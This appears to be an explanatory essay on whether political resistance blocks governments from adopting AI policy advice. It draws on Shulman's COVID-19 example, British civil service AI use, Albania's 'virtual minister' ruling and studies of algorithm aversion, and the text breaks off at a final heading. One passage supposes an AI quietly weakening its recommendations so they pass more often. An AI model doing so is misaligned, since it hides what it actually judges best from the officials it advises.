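# Whether social and political resistance can block the adoption of AI policy advice

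## The question, and the steps between advice and policy

AI policy advice is a recommendation, produced wholly or largely by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, about what a government should do. A minister, legislature or regulator still decides whether to follow, change or ignore it. Some writers on the long-term future expect such advice to become far better than anything governments get now, and to improve government enormously. Others doubt that this improvement would follow. They argue that politicians and voters act on values, faith, interests and habit as well as information, so excellent advice may go unused for decades.

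The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, but much of it concerns what happens after an AI has given its advice. Here, adoption means that the advice changes what a government does and that the change lasts. An official who consults a chatbot or drafts a memo with one has used AI but has not yet adopted its advice. Resistance is anything in the beliefs, values, interests or routines of people and institutions that keeps advice from being adopted.

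### Shulman's advisers and the COVID-19 example

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, made the hopeful case in a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Shulman argued that governing is mostly cognitive work, the kind of work where AI makes the most difference. He expected the largest change on questions that people now answer according to their loyalties, such as what a law will do or what a foreign leader intends. When the best estimate is that something is 70% likely, one camp acts as if it were certain and the other as if it were impossible, whereas an honest adviser would give both camps the 70% estimate.

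Shulman's worked example was COVID-19, starting before the first case. Public health experts knew that a coronavirus might cause the next pandemic. He put the damage at more than $10 trillion, and estimated that the yearly risk of such a disaster justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, perhaps $100 billion. Some of that money would have bought surveillance good enough to identify the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials may have had career reasons to play down bad news. With AI advisers, national leaders could have pieced together the mixed reports from below and seen a forecast of the harm to the ruling party. Local officials could have followed the AI's advice and pointed to it if a superior complained.

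Testing came next. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to develop its own test, botched it, and meanwhile stopped anyone else from testing. Contact tracing suffered badly. Shulman thought that a president with an adviser he trusted would have seen what the delay might do to his chances of re-election and overruled the agency.

Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's programme to pay for mass production of vaccines in advance, was big by historical standards, but Shulman thought that spending ten times as much or more would have been worth it. European governments haggled over the price of vaccines and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. An AI adviser would also have pointed out specific hold-ups, such as the obstacles to challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine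 works.

Blame is the most politically important part of the example. A politician who pays for a vaccine that fails looks foolish, while one who buys too little too late often escapes notice, so caution is safer for a politician's career. Shulman suggested that a publicly trusted adviser would reverse this. Politicians who followed its advice could cite it if things went wrong, and those who ignored it would have to explain why.

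This reconstruction was made with hindsight. It identifies points where better advice could have been given, but doesn't establish whether anyone would have taken it. The example also favors the argument, because hardly anyone in power wanted a pandemic, and on vaccine speed Trump's wish to win an election happened to coincide with public health. Shulman's adviser persuades leaders largely by showing them what will keep them in office. Where that differs from the public good, an adviser with the same brief would recommend something other than what is best for the public.

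### What the sceptics say

Wiblin raised several objections with Shulman on behalf of an imagined critic, who would think "hard science people" were treating society as if it were physics.

The critic would say that nobody, however intelligent, can know some things in advance without experiments that nobody will be able to run. Shulman answered that some people already forecast political and social events better than others, which would be odd if there were nothing to know. This refutes the claim that no progress is possible, but it doesn't show how much is possible. Later in the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman acknowledged that the world has only one economic history to learn from. He was sure that a superb AI would beat today's macroeconomic forecasters by a wide margin, and equally sure that it would fall far short of what it could do with data from billions of planets.

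Shulman found distrust harder to answer. People often ignore sources with good records, and they can have good reason to be suspicious. For example, a legislator might ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and receive an answer that suits OpenAI. Shulman called the ability of different parties to verify an AI's honesty a potential "linchpin" of the scheme, and he wanted people whom each faction already trusts to help build and audit the systems. He noted that leaders with such a system could act on its advice without convincing everybody else, and he accepted that some believers would prefer an AI that shielded their faith or ideology from argument.

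The last objection was that politics is about power. Wiblin observed that Democrats were sceptical of a very fast vaccine while they were running against Trump, and asked whether they might have used their own AI advisers to find ways to slow it down. Shulman replied that such sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong people. He added that if even 5% of voters took accurate assessments of blame seriously and voted on them, they could swing elections.

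That answer depends heavily on the answer about trust, since voters can punish sabotage only if they believe the adviser that exposes it. It also covers only one kind of conflict. Two parties may agree about what a policy will do and still want opposite things from it, in which case a better forecast helps each of them fight the other.

### Hall's more institutional version

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, expressed a related hope in *Building Political Superintelligence*, published in 2026 by Free Systems, the research lab he runs. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs, contest power and act. He compares AI with the printing press because printing made information widely available and AI makes it easier to find, analyse and understand.

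Hall divides the project into three layers. The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. As a precedent, he cites a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that closer coverage led voters to know more about their candidates and vote less by party, and made legislators work harder. In the representation layer, each citizen would have an automated delegate to watch council meetings, file comments on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote. The governance layer consists of rules to stop the companies that own the systems from controlling the delegates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concluded in issue 451 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that a political superintelligence is only as valuable as its interfaces with people and institutions.

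Hall concedes more to the sceptics at the outset than Shulman does, writing that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo". But his argument also faces an adoption problem, because it needs someone to adopt new institutions, while Shulman's needs a leader who listens. Hall admits that government pressure, competition and public demand are each too weak at present to make AI companies accept binding limits.

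### Six steps

Between a good recommendation and a lasting change of policy there are at least six places where things can go wrong.

1. The advice has to reach someone with the power to act on it. In Wuhan the bad news may have stalled at the local level.
2. That person has to believe it.
3. He or she has to want what it would bring. A leader may accept a forecast in full and prefer the other outcome.
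4. It has to get past every veto player, meaning each person or body whose consent the change needs. Over early testing the CDC had something close to a veto.
5. Officials have to carry it out, which for a vaccine means factories, trials, regulators and clinics.
6. Later governments have to keep it.

Scholars who study how governments use research have drawn similar ladders. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) used a survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists about what had become of their work. Its rungs were transmission to practitioners, understanding, citation, efforts to adopt, influence on decisions, and application. The main barrier was at the first rung, whether researchers passed their results on at all. These are self-reports, and researchers are not the most reliable judges of their own influence. Still, if the pattern holds for governments,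 AI offers an easy gain, because a minister can question it directly at any hour. But this ladder has no separate rungs for wanting the result or for surviving a veto, the steps where sceptics expect trouble.

Landry and colleagues also set out an older distinction between three kinds of use. Instrumental use leads to a decision that nobody would otherwise have made. Conceptual use supplies new ideas without changing decisions, and symbolic use lends authority to views the user already held. Only instrumental use can amount to adoption, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from symbolic use, because a leader who cites the AI to deflect blame looks the same whether or not the AI changed the decision.

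### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time. The share of recommendations that survive all six is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. If an AI became so credible that whoever received its advice always believed it, one factor of 0.8 would become 1, and the share would rise only to about 33%. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Share that survives |
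|---|---|
| All six steps at 80% | 26% |
| Belief certain, the other five at 80% | 33% |
| Reach, belief and execution certain, the other three at 80% | 51% |
| Two independent tries at every step, each at 80% | 78% |
| Veto step at 10%, the other five at 80% | 3% |
| Veto step at 10%, belief certain, the other four at 80% | 4% |

Perfect credibility would add almost nothing if vetoes stop most of the advice, but a great deal if most of it fails because it isn't believed. If 10% of advice is believed and 80% passes each of the other steps, making belief certain would multiply the amount that becomes policy by ten. So a good part of the disagreement between Shulman and his critics is about which step stops the most advice, and we can't learn that by multiplying the rates together.

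The 80% figure has no solid support either. This style of calculation comes from the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, whose model made the success of any American federal programme look like a paradox. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities. He concluded that the supposed proof depended on its assumptions, and that the model fitted only one special case of how governments carry out policy.

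The steps are not really independent, either. If 80% is the share of recommendations reaching a step that pass it, multiplying the rates gives the correct total. If 80% is each step's success rate over all recommendations, the total could be anywhere from 80%, if the same fifth of recommendations fails at every step, to zero, if every recommendation fails at some step.

Changing one step also changes the others, and Shulman's argument depends on this. Once the public believes the adviser, a leader who ignores it risks losing votes, so the leader has more reason to want what it recommends. An obstructive agency also finds its position harder to defend. Perfect belief would then do much better than 33%. But belief can also make adoption harder. When the opposition sees a credible forecast that a policy will work and win votes for the government, it learns exactly what to obstruct.

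### Blocking, delaying and altering

Blocking keeps a recommendation out indefinitely, whereas delaying only postpones it. The difference matters because an adviser who can try again after a refusal has much better odds, as the table's row for two tries shows (though a second try is seldom independent of the first). The harm from a delay depends on how quickly the advice loses its value. A pension reform that arrives five years late may still deliver most of its benefits, but a virus test that arrives after the virus has spread is much less useful. For the people who fell ill in the meantime, the delay was as bad as a block.

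An adviser can also alter the advice so that it passes. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, Zeckhauser (1981) built a theory of policy choice on the premise that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined how lawmakers spread benefits and costs in ten pieces of environmental legislation by combining measures, phasing them in, or manipulating uncertainty about their effects. In a hypothetical case, a reform worth 100 with a 20% chance of passing has an expected value of 20, while a weaker version worth 60 with a 70% chance has an expected value of 42, so an adviser who cares about results should recommend the weaker version.

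An AI could make that calculation for every recommendation it gave. Governments would then accept its advice more often, but the advice would propose less. A count of accepted recommendations would understate the resistance, because much of its effect would have come before anyone in government saw the draft.

### How near present systems are

In this dispute, a highly capable system means an AI that forecasts, plans and argues better than the best human experts in nearly every policy field. By Hall's evidence from 2026, current systems fall short of that, more in some tasks than in others. He reports remarkable progress in forecasting geopolitical events, with "a lot of room to run". In an experiment on shareholder votes, an AI matched professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its answer. When he asked a group of AI agents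 with different goals to govern themselves, they expanded a constitution of under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing of substance done.

Some of the failures have little to do with the models' intelligence. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall described how every model his lab tested in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-of-centre views. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from their content, while the party's own newspaper kept its archives open. Licensing deals with a few publishers might fix much of this without any advance in the models. Free Systems gives an example of AI help that a lawmaker already finds valuable: a US congressman told Hall that he relies on Anthropic's model Claude to outline legislation. Whether this use leads to adoption depends on what the congressman,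 his colleagues and their successors do with the outlines.

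## How governments use AI advice now, and where they have set limits

By December 2026, British civil servants were using AI for policy work on a large scale, and ministers openly allowed it. Governments have been far slower to give AI formal authority. Albania went furthest by calling an AI system a minister, but its Constitutional Court then found that the system was not legally a minister.

### Reading, summarising and drafting in Britain

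The 2025 Civil Service People Survey, which drew responses from 343,961 officials in 102 public bodies, asked how much time they thought AI tools had saved them. *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that 27% said an hour or more a week. The share was 57% at the science and technology department, 54% at business and trade, 50% at the Treasury, 49% at energy and 48% at the Foreign Office. These are officials' own guesses. AI is clearly common in the offices that make policy, but the figures don't show what officials used it for, and someone could save an hour a week by having a chatbot tidy emails.

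The Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes two AI tools built for policy work. Redbox can summarise the recommendations in policy documents, and it had more than 1,000 users across the Cabinet Office and the science department. Consult groups and summarises responses to public consultations. Head Topics reports that when the business and trade department studied Redbox, officials saved time on some tasks, such as producing research, but took longer on others, such as analysing data. Time savings are weak evidence of how much a tool influences policy.

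A minister who reads only an AI summary depends on what the model picked out. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, compared four ways of reading documents with AI, using 63 United Nations texts. An official might, for example, paste one consultation response into a chat window or run a whole archive through a commercial model. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four. They call the choice a governance decision because it shapes the evidence a government will act on, though an official in a hurry may make it without noticing.

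Two major British reviews have used AI for this kind of reading. In October 2024 the defence minister Luke Pollard disclosed that AI was helping the Strategic Defence Review team analyse over 8,000 responses, totalling more than 2.2 million words (Army Technology, *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*, 2024). Pollard said that AI was no replacement for human judgment. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 147 hours, or four working weeks, to read all the responses, so the team could have read everything itself.

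The other was the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets. *The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the *New Statesman*, reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money. His conclusion that foreign software now helps decide how much Britain spends on housing, schools, hospitals and border control goes further than his evidence. Analysing a bid could mean anything from checking its sums to ranking it against others, and Dunn names no bid whose outcome the analysis changed.

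Dunn's most striking claim is that an act of parliament contains text written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. His source is an unnamed official who works on bringing AI into government. In April 2025, the official and some colleagues read that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to write laws with AI. They were amused, because they believed Britain had already done it, and decided to keep quiet. Dunn doesn't identify the act, so outsiders can't look up the text or find out whether the model drafted a clause or only polished one.

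Simon Case, who was cabinet secretary until late 2024, told Dunn that he saw no reason to resist a technology that could save so much time in writing legislation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that a single word might decide a court case decades from now. Her objection suggests that the wording of a law can be part of the policy. Officials still make the policy if they have already decided what a clause should do in every case that matters, even when a model writes it. But if the model's wording settles a point they overlooked, the model has made a small piece of policy, possibly without anyone noticing.

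### What detection software can establish

On 2 December 2026 *The Telegraph* published a check of 260 policy documents that British central government had released over four months. Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), a Russian account of the article, reports that 7% of the documents, or about 18, were wholly AI-generated or prepared with AI's help. Such text made up 85% of one Ministry of Defence paper. AiF's *Telegraph*, another Russian account, dates that paper to 30 October and reports shares above 70% in papers from the Foreign Office and the environment department.

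The newspaper used Pangram, a program trained on large collections of text to estimate the probability that a passage was written by a machine. The company claims a false-alarm rate of one in 24,000, according to The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, or 0.01% (one in 10,000), according to another Economist article, which Mint republished as *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*. Independent evidence also suggests that errors are rare. University of Chicago researchers found an error rate near zero on longer texts, and Pangram flags very few parliamentary speeches from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly any could have been machine-written.

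Even at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, 260 human-written documents would produce an average of 0.03 false alarms. If the company's rate holds for policy papers, nearly all of the 18 flagged documents contain AI text. Infox.ru warns that errors are more likely when a person has reworked AI text or mixed it with their own writing.

Pangram estimates only who wrote a paper's text, though, and for the question of advice that matters more than false alarms. If an official spent months settling a policy and then had a model write it up, the paper would be flagged. But an official could ask a chatbot which of three options to choose, accept the answer and explain it in their own words, and the paper would pass as human. So the 7% isn't even a lower bound on the share of papers that AI advice has shaped.

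Two political papers that Pangram flagged as mostly AI-written belong to the first kind, if their authors described the writing process accurately. Louise Haigh, an MP close to then-incoming prime minister Andy Burnham, said AI had handled "version control". Mainstream, a Labour group, said a co-author of its manifesto had used Anthropic's Claude to compare two people's separately drafted sections and unify their voice. The article in Mint raises a fair objection to this kind of use: writing forces authors to tighten their arguments, and AI prose can hide where they haven't.

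Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden checked thousands of British parliamentary texts and attributed none of Burnham's to AI, LBC reported in *Are politicians allowed to use AI?*. In November a newspaper photographed one of his aides on a train, using ChatGPT to make a keynote speech more emotive. The chatbot recommended a passage about the working men's clubs and choirs that disappeared with the old industries, according to Head Topics. This suggestion concerned the speech's content, but no policy is known to have depended on it.

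AI text is growing in the same way in legislatures. In Britain, Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) covers the Napier and Chalmers results. The Swedish results come from Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*.

| Texts | AI text found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 260 Whitehall policy documents, over four months | 7% of documents | Infox.ru |
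| British parliamentary debates | One word in ten | The Economist |
| 4,200 motions in the British parliament since 2022 | 243 motions; yearly share up from 3.5% to 15% | Holyrood |
| About 3,000 Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session | Nearly 10% of motions | Chalmers University of Technology |
| Bills proposed in Norway's parliament | One-third of bills | The Economist |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because one counts words and the others count documents that contain some AI text. The Norwegian figure comes from a separate analysis that The Economist cites. Parliamentary motions and speeches usually change nothing by themselves.

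### Permission without records

In April 2026 an MP asked the Ministry of Defence whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the previous 12 months. Pollard did not answer yes or no. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), he wrote that officials may use approved tools to help draft both but remain responsible for finalising and approving the result. In November, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a Freedom of Information request had shown the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. *The Telegraph* reported its finding about the ministry's 85% paper less than three weeks later.

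The ministry therefore has a rule about who is responsible for a document but no central way of knowing what a model contributed to it. AI can then come to shape a department's thinking without any minister deciding that it should, as officials accept a suggested paragraph or list of options and each choice is too small to need approval. This would count as adoption only if it changed a decision and the change lasted. Nobody could confirm or rule that out from the ministry's central records.

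American defence officials have been more open about their motives. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* describes an official who told a short-staffed team to use the department's AI service for a report that Congress had demanded. A week later, the team called the result its best report in five years. The official did not identify the report. Congress required just over 500 such reports in 2000 and more than 1,400 by 2020, which helps explain the appeal of using AI. But Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so if a model determines what goes into one, it affects what legislators learn.

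Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said in 2025 that he consults ChatGPT for a second opinion. This is closer to taking advice than the drafting cases are, because a second opinion could change his mind, though he has not named a decision that it changed.

Resistance inside government has sometimes had little to do with the quality of the tools. A former adviser at the British science and technology department complained to Dunn that staff there couldn't use the AI tools they were supposed to make policy for. Their senior officials shared a server with the Cabinet Office and worried that people in Downing Street might see embarrassing questions put to the internal chatbot. A Cabinet Office source said that the office couldn't see the department's data and wouldn't have been interested in it. A better model would not have eased that worry, and might have made it worse by attracting franker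 questions.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's platform for online services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents bore its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The news agency AP (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a "minister" in his new cabinet on 12 September and tasked it with tackling corruption. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* describes its field as public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state.

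The legal arrangement was more modest than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees, on 12 and 15 September, that made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reported an explanation from Begaj's office that the first decree gave a function to Rama. Rama gave the avatar the floor in parliament on the basis that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, the avatar said it was hurt at being called unconstitutional.

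Corruption investigations then reached the system's creators, as the Italian outlet Startmag reported in *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. The investigations weaken the case for letting the software handle tenders, because the people who build and configure a procurement system can favour a bidder as easily as the officials it was meant to keep honest. They can't prove that the software handles tenders badly.

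Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found neither in the constitution nor in any law. The court took up the case in May 2026 and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. The court's announcement, which Epoka e Re printed in full in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), covers three grounds on which the court might have reviewed the decrees.

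The court can test general rules against the constitution, but it found that these provisions affected only the prime minister and set no general rule. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also review whether someone may hold a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

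With all three routes closed, the majority did not examine the merits, so the court never ruled that the appointment was constitutional. It left the decrees in force, partly on the reasoning that they had not appointed a minister. The full reasons came out on 9 November. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), an Albanian news report on them, the court described Diella as a platform that helps process data in public procurement and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently.

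The court also said that using AI in government cannot change the constitutional and legal order under which officials exercise public powers and answer for them. A technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The court's conditions for using such a tool include a clear legal basis, human oversight, cybersecurity, protection of personal data and safeguards against discrimination. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports another condition, that institutions must be able to suspend a system when someone may have manipulated its data.

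Three judges disagreed with the majority in some way. Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, arguing that the court should decide the merits and that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They thought presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Another judge agreed with the result but thought the first ground was sufficient, and warned that ruling on grounds the deputies had never raised could make it harder to bring such cases later.

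Shulman suggests that officials could deflect blame by citing an AI's advice. The Albanian court held in its reasons that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power, and that technology is no excuse for evading it. Citing the AI would therefore not shift the blame in court, but an Albanian official could still cite it to voters or an angry superior, and perhaps that would be enough to save a career.

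### Does resistance stop AI at the door of office?

These cases may suggest that resistance does not keep AI from shaping drafts, but they offer very little evidence that it keeps AI from holding office. In Albania, the people who resisted lost their case. Diella did not hold a minister's powers because the law gives those powers to persons and public bodies, and because the president's decrees had put the responsibility on Rama from the start. If the two dissenters had been in the majority, Albania would be a clear example of resistance blocking an AI from office. Instead, it is a single case in which the government never quite tried to do in law what it had announced to the press.

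An official's formal authority over an AI system's decisions may also matter less than it seems. Suppose an official approves 999 of every 1,000 tender decisions the system proposes. The official holds the power and bears the responsibility, as the Albanian court requires. But the approval rate could be that high because the system is excellent, or because the official has stopped reading the proposals of a poor one. To find out which, someone would have to insert known errors into the proposals and count how many the official caught.

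The evidence on drafts is much stronger, because AI text has turned up in so many places. But most of this use never met resistance, so it doesn't show that resistance failed. None of the MPs behind the 243 British motions had disclosed using AI. When The Economist approached Parliament's most prolific users, they most often responded with surprise and denial. Burnham, however, did face criticism, with critics calling him an artificial prime minister over a few lines in a speech.

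This kind of secrecy is a drawback for anyone who hopes that AI will improve policy, because a minister who hides the AI's role can't cite its record to defend an unpopular recommendation. The AI's text still gets adopted, but its acceptance depends on the minister's own credibility.

### How to tell advice from wording

To show that an AI's advice had changed a policy, an investigator would need to know what the officials favoured before they consulted it, what they asked, what it recommended and what the government then did. The request matters because "Make this clearer" and "Which of these should we choose?" can both leave AI text in the final paper, but only the second asks for advice. The public evidence covers only the finished document in most of the cases above, and not even that for the Spending Review and Kristersson's second opinions.

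Records alone would not show whether AI advice changed a decision, since officials change their minds for many reasons and would sometimes have reached the model's answer on their own. A government could test this by taking 200 decisions on which officials have written down their first preference and having a model make a recommendation on each. Officials would see the recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the decisions, and the rest would stay sealed.

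Suppose officials switch from their first preference to the model's choice in 30 of the 100 cases where they see that choice, and in 10 of the 100 where it stays sealed. The advice has then changed about 20 decisions in every 100. Without the sealed cases, a supporter would have credited it with 30. The government would still have to check, after a change of minister, how many of the changes had lasted.

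Where nobody asks a model for a recommendation, a department could run a cheaper test based on the four reading methods that Turobov and Coyle compared. It could process the same consultation in several ways, give each summary to a separate team, and compare the options that the teams draw up for the minister. Each method would need several teams, because even two teams with identical summaries would sometimes disagree.

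## Whether officials and citizens trust advice from a machine

Officials can't adopt advice they don't believe. For decades, psychologists have studied when people believe machines, and their results can look contradictory. People often give more weight to advice from a formula than from a stranger, but many abandon the formula after seeing it make a mistake. Most also trust their own judgment too much to make full use of either source. Some of this wariness is irrational, but some is reasonable because a knowledgeable adviser may still have reasons to mislead.

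### Algorithm aversion

People often prefer a human forecaster's advice to a machine's, even when the machine's has proved more accurate. This tendency is called algorithm aversion, and *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) starts from earlier evidence that statistical formulas predict better than people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared formulas with human judges on questions such as who would do well academically or break parole, and found the formulas more accurate. A later analysis of 136 studies found them about 10% more accurate on average.

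The three psychologists ran five experiments to find out what causes it. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They used data on real past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview ratings, to predict how each would rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In an unpaid first stage, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, another made 15 predictions of its own, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

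People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, although its predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and their own only $1.38. The pattern held in two experiments on airline passenger numbers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters at work had watched the model win, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. (In the smaller airline experiment, the effect among people who had seen the model win was too weak to rule out chance. A repeat with 1,036 participants found it clearly.)

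Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the first experiment, confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen its mistakes. Seeing a person's errors, which were larger, lowered confidence in the person in only one of four experiments. Most participants who rated the model and the person equally still bet on the person.

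The participants were students and online workers playing for a few dollars. A minister has much more to lose from a bad forecast, but also more to lose from having publicly backed a machine that got it wrong, so higher stakes could make ministers either more or less willing to rely on one.

A more capable adviser makes fewer mistakes, which should help it win trust. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that some margin of superiority must be large enough to win people over, although halving the error was not enough. But political events depend partly on luck, so even a perfect judge of the odds will sometimes look wrong. If an adviser correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them won't happen. Opponents of Shulman's honest adviser, which says 70% when both political camps claim certainty, will therefore have apparent failures to quote.

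In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry about this kind of failure in programs where many AI agents stand in for a population, so that officials can try out a policy before imposing it. Officials who champion a new tool use up political capital on it, and a failed pilot can make wider use impossible. They compare this to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public sentiment took more than forty years to recover. This is an extreme case, because a reactor accident is much more frightening than a poor forecast.

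*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found, in three experiments that paid participants for accuracy, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A finance minister, for example, might accept a recommended budget of £4.1 billion after rounding it to £4 billion, which would preserve nearly all of the advice. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms to forecast, and those that did made fewer errors, but this may be because well-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

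### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency when the researchers changed only the label on a piece of advice. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the person's actual weight. Because an average is a simple algorithm applied to people's opinions, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm.

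The researchers measured how far each participant moved from the first guess towards the advice. Someone who ignored the advice scored 0, and someone who adopted it completely scored 1. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. If a participant first guessed 143 pounds and the advice was 163, an average shift would have moved the guess to 152 for the algorithm and 149 for the people.

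Neither group moved far enough toward the advice. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, moving halfway is generally most accurate, and the average of 415 people deserves more than half the weight. So the participants preferred the algorithm's judgment to other people's, but not to their own.

The two sets of findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than their own judgment or another person's. People lost confidence after seeing errors, rather than disliking algorithms from the start.

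Appreciation also weakened in two situations that are common in government: when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when the participants were experts. In a comparison of 301 lay people with 70 national-security professionals, the professionals relied less on the algorithm, which reduced their accuracy. The experienced forecasters who advise ministers may therefore be the hardest to convince. Researchers can also misjudge how much people trust algorithms. Those whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome of one of the experiments expected aversion.

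### Advice that people have to act on

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what the experiments ask people to do. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It found that people rated AI and human advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it, but generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. For example, people rated a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, but were more willing to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little to do with them personally.

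A survey of whether people think AI gives good advice may therefore overstate how much of that advice they would take. Most of this evidence concerns consumers. A minister's decision is partly distant, because other people will usually live with the policy, but the minister's own career may also depend on it.

In *GenAI*, Sergiu Burlacu, a researcher in Italy, ran a discrete choice experiment with 813 Italian policymakers. This method shows people several versions of a product and infers what they value from the ones they pick. The product was a summary of the scientific evidence on a policy, and the versions differed in price, delivery time, and whether experts, an AI, or an AI with expert review had produced them.

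The policymakers strongly disliked summaries that came from an AI alone, even after allowing for the money and time saved. At a given price and delivery time, they most preferred AI summaries reviewed by experts, ahead of summaries by experts alone. Burlacu told some participants that the AI was a general-purpose model and others that it had passed validation for this kind of work. The second description significantly raised acceptance of AI-assisted summaries. Participants' attitudes to AI changed the size of these effects, but their gender and institutional role did not.

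This is encouraging for AI advice, but the participants responded to a description of validation, so a misleading certificate might have worked as well as a real one. Similarly, as AI systems improve, expert review may make their summaries more credible without making them much more accurate, because a reviewer who knows less than the AI may catch few of its errors.

### Selective adherence

People who accept a machine's advice in general can also show selective adherence, following the advice when it agrees with what they already believed and ignoring it otherwise.

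Two experiments used predictions about teachers' performance to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In the first, participants also saw evidence that contradicted the prediction, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm. In the second, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm. The tendency therefore isn't inevitable, but the scandal may have made these officials unusually careful, and it's unclear how long that care lasts.

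Selective adherence can make advice look influential when it has changed nothing. Suppose an AI agrees with a minister's first preference on 70 of 100 decisions, and the minister follows it on those and overrules it on the other 30. The acceptance rate is 70%, but every decision is what it would have been without the AI. A more accurate AI would not help this minister. If the minister's first preferences are often wrong, it would disagree with them more often, and the acceptance rate would fall.

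### What changes the public's mind

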